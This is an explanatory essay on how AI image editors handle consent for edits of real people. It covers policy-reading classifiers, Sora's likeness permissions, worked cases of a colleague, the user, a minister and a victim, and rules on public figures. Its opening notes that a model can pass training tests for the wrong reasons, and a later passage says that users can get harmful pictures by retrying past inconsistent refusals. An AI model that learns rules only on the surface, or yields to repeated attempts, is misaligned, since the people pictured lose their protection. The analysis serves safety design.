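Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, has the model use written principles to criticize and revise its own responses. OpenAI uses a related technique, deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the relevant rules before it answers. OpenAI says such techniques help but are not a complete solution, because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For example, a model that had learned to refuse requests involving bikinis, rather than to protect the people wearing them, would pass a test about bikinis but still fulfill the same requests for leotards.

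*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. The tests use a small number of examples to cover as many of the Spec's points as possible, so a good overall score would be weak evidence that a model reliably protects people in photographs.

### Classifiers that read a policy

A classifier can also read the policy each time it checks something, so a company can change its rules by editing the policy instead of training a new classifier. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer supplies a policy and the text to check, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy.

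In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) built an image classifier called SafeGuard-VL. They first taught it to describe harmful pictures frankly, using about 100,000 images from the internet. One model wrote a caption for each image, usually leaving out the worst details, and a more permissive model added them. They then had the classifier judge images under written policies and rewarded it whenever its verdict matched the correct label for that policy.

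On UnsafeBench, a test with nine categories of harmful images, SafeGuard-VL scored 72.2 out of 100, ShieldGemma 2 scored 47.3, and Llama Guard scored 22.7. To test the effect of changing the policy, Piao and colleagues made about 60 pairs of pictures. An image editor turned each unsafe picture into a safe one by changing only the offending part, for example replacing a weapon with a camera. People then labeled the same pictures under five policies. They labeled none unsafe under the most permissive policy and 59% unsafe under the strictest, which prohibited even a couple's embrace. Earlier classifiers did much worse under policies they had not seen in training, and SafeGuard-VL handled those policies better.

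The two pictures in each of these pairs differ visibly, but a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so a rule against intimate edits "unless the person shown has agreed" would not help by itself. But such a classifier reads text, so the company could add facts to its input, such as which account first posted the photograph or whether the woman has given permission.

Some useful facts are already in the conversation. Of the Grok cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, 75% combined at least two types of edit. In one example, a user unhappy with an earlier result told Grok to change the person's position. Checking only this last message would not show how far the user had already altered the picture.

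In *It Takes Two*, training on contextual integrity made a model more careful with its user's information. A model needs to be just as careful with facts about people who cannot see what it discloses, such as a user's colleague.

### Consent recorded in advance

A company can also collect consent before anyone makes a request. OpenAI did this in its Sora video app, launched in September 2025. Users could record a short video of themselves, which let the app verify their identity and reproduce their appearance and voice. They then chose who could use this likeness and could later withdraw permission. When a friend asked for a video of one of these users, the app could look up whether the friend had permission.

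This works well for people who sign up. The colleague never did, so her protection depends on what the system does when it finds no record. If it treats a missing record as a refusal, it protects her but also blocks requests involving people who would have agreed but never registered. If it relies on the user's word, it does not protect her at all. OpenAI relied on the user's word for Sora users' photographs of family and friends.

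A record also has to specify what the person agreed to. A "yes" beside the professional model's name would let the shop, or anyone else, put her in pictures she had never considered, and it would not satisfy the EU's new ban.

### Four requests

The Model Spec makes several facts relevant, including whether information is private, whether someone holds public office, whether the material is sexual and what the user evidently intends. Consent matters a great deal in some requests and hardly at all in others:

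| Request | Facts that decide it | What the model cannot establish | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a colleague in swimwear | She is real, she is someone else, and she has not agreed | Whether a claim that she agreed is true | Refuse |
| Put the user in swimwear | The user is the adult in the photograph | Whether that is true, without a further check | Usually make the edit |
| Caricature a minister | She holds office, and the picture is neither sexual nor deceptive | What the user will do with it | Draw it |
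| Write a removal request for a victim | She is in the picture and did not agree to its publication | Whether her account is true | Write it |

#### The colleague

Suppose a user uploads a colleague's staff portrait and writes, "Put my colleague in a bikini." The colleague is probably real and is not the user, but the request doesn't show whether she has agreed. The Model Spec's ban on erotica does not clearly cover a bikini, and the assumption of good intentions favors making the edit. But OpenAI's usage policy prohibits using her likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people, so a model that applied only the erotica rule might produce a picture that the company forbids.

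It is better for the model to presume that the woman in the picture has not agreed, as the Oversight Board did for sexualized impersonation. The model can still help with a harmless purpose. If the user wants a funny invitation to an office beach party, it can draw a group of invented people. If the user says that she would hate the picture, the model no longer has to presume, because he has told it that she would object.

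#### The user's own photograph

"Put me in a bikini" leads to the same picture as "put my friend in a bikini," but refusing it does more harm. The user loses some control over her own image and has nobody else to ask. A friend who has agreed to an edit can make the request from her own account, so she loses little if the model won't take the user's word that she agreed.

OpenAI's assumption that users have the rights to what they upload also favors making the edit. The model should still look for contradictions, such as an earlier message in which the user called the same woman "my ex". It also has to consider her age, because the user's agreement would not be enough if she were under 18.

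#### The minister

Suppose a user asks a model for a caricature of the health minister asleep on a heap of unanswered letters from patients. The minister would probably refuse permission, but the model should draw it anyway. If officials could veto pictures that mocked how they did their jobs, voters would lose an old and useful way of criticizing them.

When a user asks for a picture mocking a politician, the model can look up whether she holds the office the user says she does. It cannot know whether the user will present the picture as a photograph, but it can make this difficult by drawing a cartoon, because a cartoon style is harder to remove than a label that can be cropped out. OpenAI allows political content for a broad audience, and the user's explicit request overrides the default against mocking individuals.

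Small changes to the request could reverse the decision. If the user wanted the minister shown in her underwear, her consent would matter again, because her holding office doesn't entitle anyone to see her undressed. If he wanted a caption accusing her of taking bribes, the model would have to consider whether the accusation was true.

#### The victim

A woman says someone has posted a fake nude of her on a website, and she wants help writing a removal request. Her message describes a sexual image, names a man she suspects and includes her address. A filter for sexual words or personal data could easily block the message. The user is the person who did not consent, and the suspect's wish to keep the picture online deserves no weight.

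The model cannot confirm that she is in the picture, but it doesn't have to, because she will sign the request and the website can restore a picture it removed by mistake. For a site covered by the US Take It Down Act, the draft should include the details the Act requires. It should leave out the suspect's name, because the request does not need it and she may not be able to connect the suspect to the picture. If she considers sending X a copyright notice instead, the model should warn her that the person who posted the picture would receive her name and address.

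A 16-year-old victim should be able to get the same help. OpenAI prohibits all sexual content involving minors except non-graphic accounts of harm that someone has suffered.

### What a claim of consent is worth

One objection to asking about consent is that a model cannot verify the answer, so honest users have to answer questions and people who lie still get their pictures. The seriousness of this problem depends on how many honest people claim to have consent.

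The invented 1,000 swimwear requests included 450 from users editing themselves, 300 harmful edits of other people and 100 edits to which other people had agreed. Suppose that the model again refuses when the chance of harm exceeds one in six, and that all the honest users explain their requests truthfully:

- If the model accepts the claim "this is me", up to 90 of the 300 harmful users (30%) can lie before refusing becomes the better rule, because 90 out of 540 is one in six.
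- If it accepts the claim "she has agreed", only 20 of them (about 7%) can lie, because 20 out of 120 is also one in six.

The model therefore has good reason to accept the first claim more readily than the second. These limits do not show how many people would lie. Users of Grok had little need to lie, and many more might lie once an honest answer led to a refusal. A company that expects this needs evidence the user cannot simply type, such as a live photograph or permission recorded by the other person.

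OpenAI points out that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows what will happen to its output. This is a strong reason to give the model more information from outside the conversation, but a weaker reason to ignore consent, because a model that makes every edit also makes an assumption about the colleague that is wrong for most of these requests.

### Checking faces

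Gathering better evidence can reduce privacy. A company could protect some people from misuse of their faces by identifying anyone in an uploaded photograph, but it would have to collect images of everyone's face to do so. The Oversight Board rejected a similar idea for social networks.

A narrower check, like Meta's comparison with live photographs of the user, avoids most of this because it does not require identifying anyone else. When the user uploads the colleague's portrait, the software still has to analyze her face briefly without her permission, but the company could delete the result immediately. That seems a small intrusion compared with the edit it prevents.

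The narrow check is enough for a rule that lets people edit themselves, but not for one that also lets them edit consenting friends, because the system would then have to find the friend's record. Searching only friends who have registered and given this user permission would involve far fewer people than searching the whole population.

### Who counts as a public figure

A model that treats public figures, such as ministers, differently from private people, such as colleagues, has to tell them apart. In the Delft study, Qwen3.5 had 52% accuracy on public roles, which would be far too low for a rule that gave private people strong protection and public figures almost none.

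When the model named someone, the name was right in 84.9% of the cases that Fontana and colleagues checked. Most of the model's mistakes were among private individuals, content creators and people with other roles. A health minister is easier to identify, especially for a model that can search the web.

More worryingly, the human annotators often disagreed about whether someone was a private individual or a creator of adult content. A model that mistook an ordinary woman for a creator of adult content might assume that she was used to sexual pictures of herself. That assumption would be wrong even about a real adult performer, as Mikomi's objections show. A sensible rule would therefore ignore public roles when the picture is sexual and consider them only for satire, criticism and information about official work. A wrong guess about someone's role would then block some satire of little-known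 officials, but it would not lead to sexual fakes.

### Legitimate work

A presumption of non-consent also hinders people who have permission. The clothing shop would have to photograph its model again in every garment, and a costume designer could not try out a revealing outfit on an actor who had approved the idea.

Businesses can often supply evidence of consent that individual users cannot. The shop probably has a signed contract with the professional model, and its developer could state in the system's instructions that every photograph comes with such a contract. The Model Spec gives developers more authority than users. But a company selling a "nudification" app could make the same claim, so the AI company would need to verify who its customer is, ask to see some of the contracts and cut off customers who lie. Small studios and individual artists would find these checks harder to meet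 than large retailers would.

An exception for documented work would also not cover informal projects among friends. A student might want to edit a classmate into a swimsuit for a film they are making together. If the classmate can make the edit from her own account and send it to him, the presumption is only an inconvenience. If the system cannot verify her identity either, the presumption will prevent some harmless work, and a company should admit this when it adopts the rule.

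### Judgment and predictability

Case-by-case judgment can make a model inconsistent. Two users might send the same request in slightly different words and get opposite answers, and neither could look up the reason in a published rule. OpenAI argues that specific guidance reduces this variation and makes behavior easier for users and researchers to understand. Specific guidance also gives the public something definite to criticize.

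Inconsistent refusals help users who keep trying. If a model wrongly allowed 5% of harmful requests and each attempt were independent, a user who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one picture. The company could reduce this risk by counting refused attempts and suspending users who persist.

But a fixed rule can still depend on who is involved. "Do not sexualize a real person other than the user" is about as short and predictable as "do not show nudity". The model needs judgment to decide whether a picture is sexual, whether the person is real and whether she is the user. The Delft annotators sometimes disagreed on such questions, so the company would have to add examples of difficult cases, as OpenAI does in the Model Spec.

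That rule would protect the colleague, but it would not stop a stranger from adding a hijab to a woman's photograph to mock her. A rule against all edits to religious clothing would stop the stranger but also block a Muslim woman who wanted to see herself in a new headscarf. For edits like these, a model has to consider who is asking, who is in the picture and what the user has said about that person.
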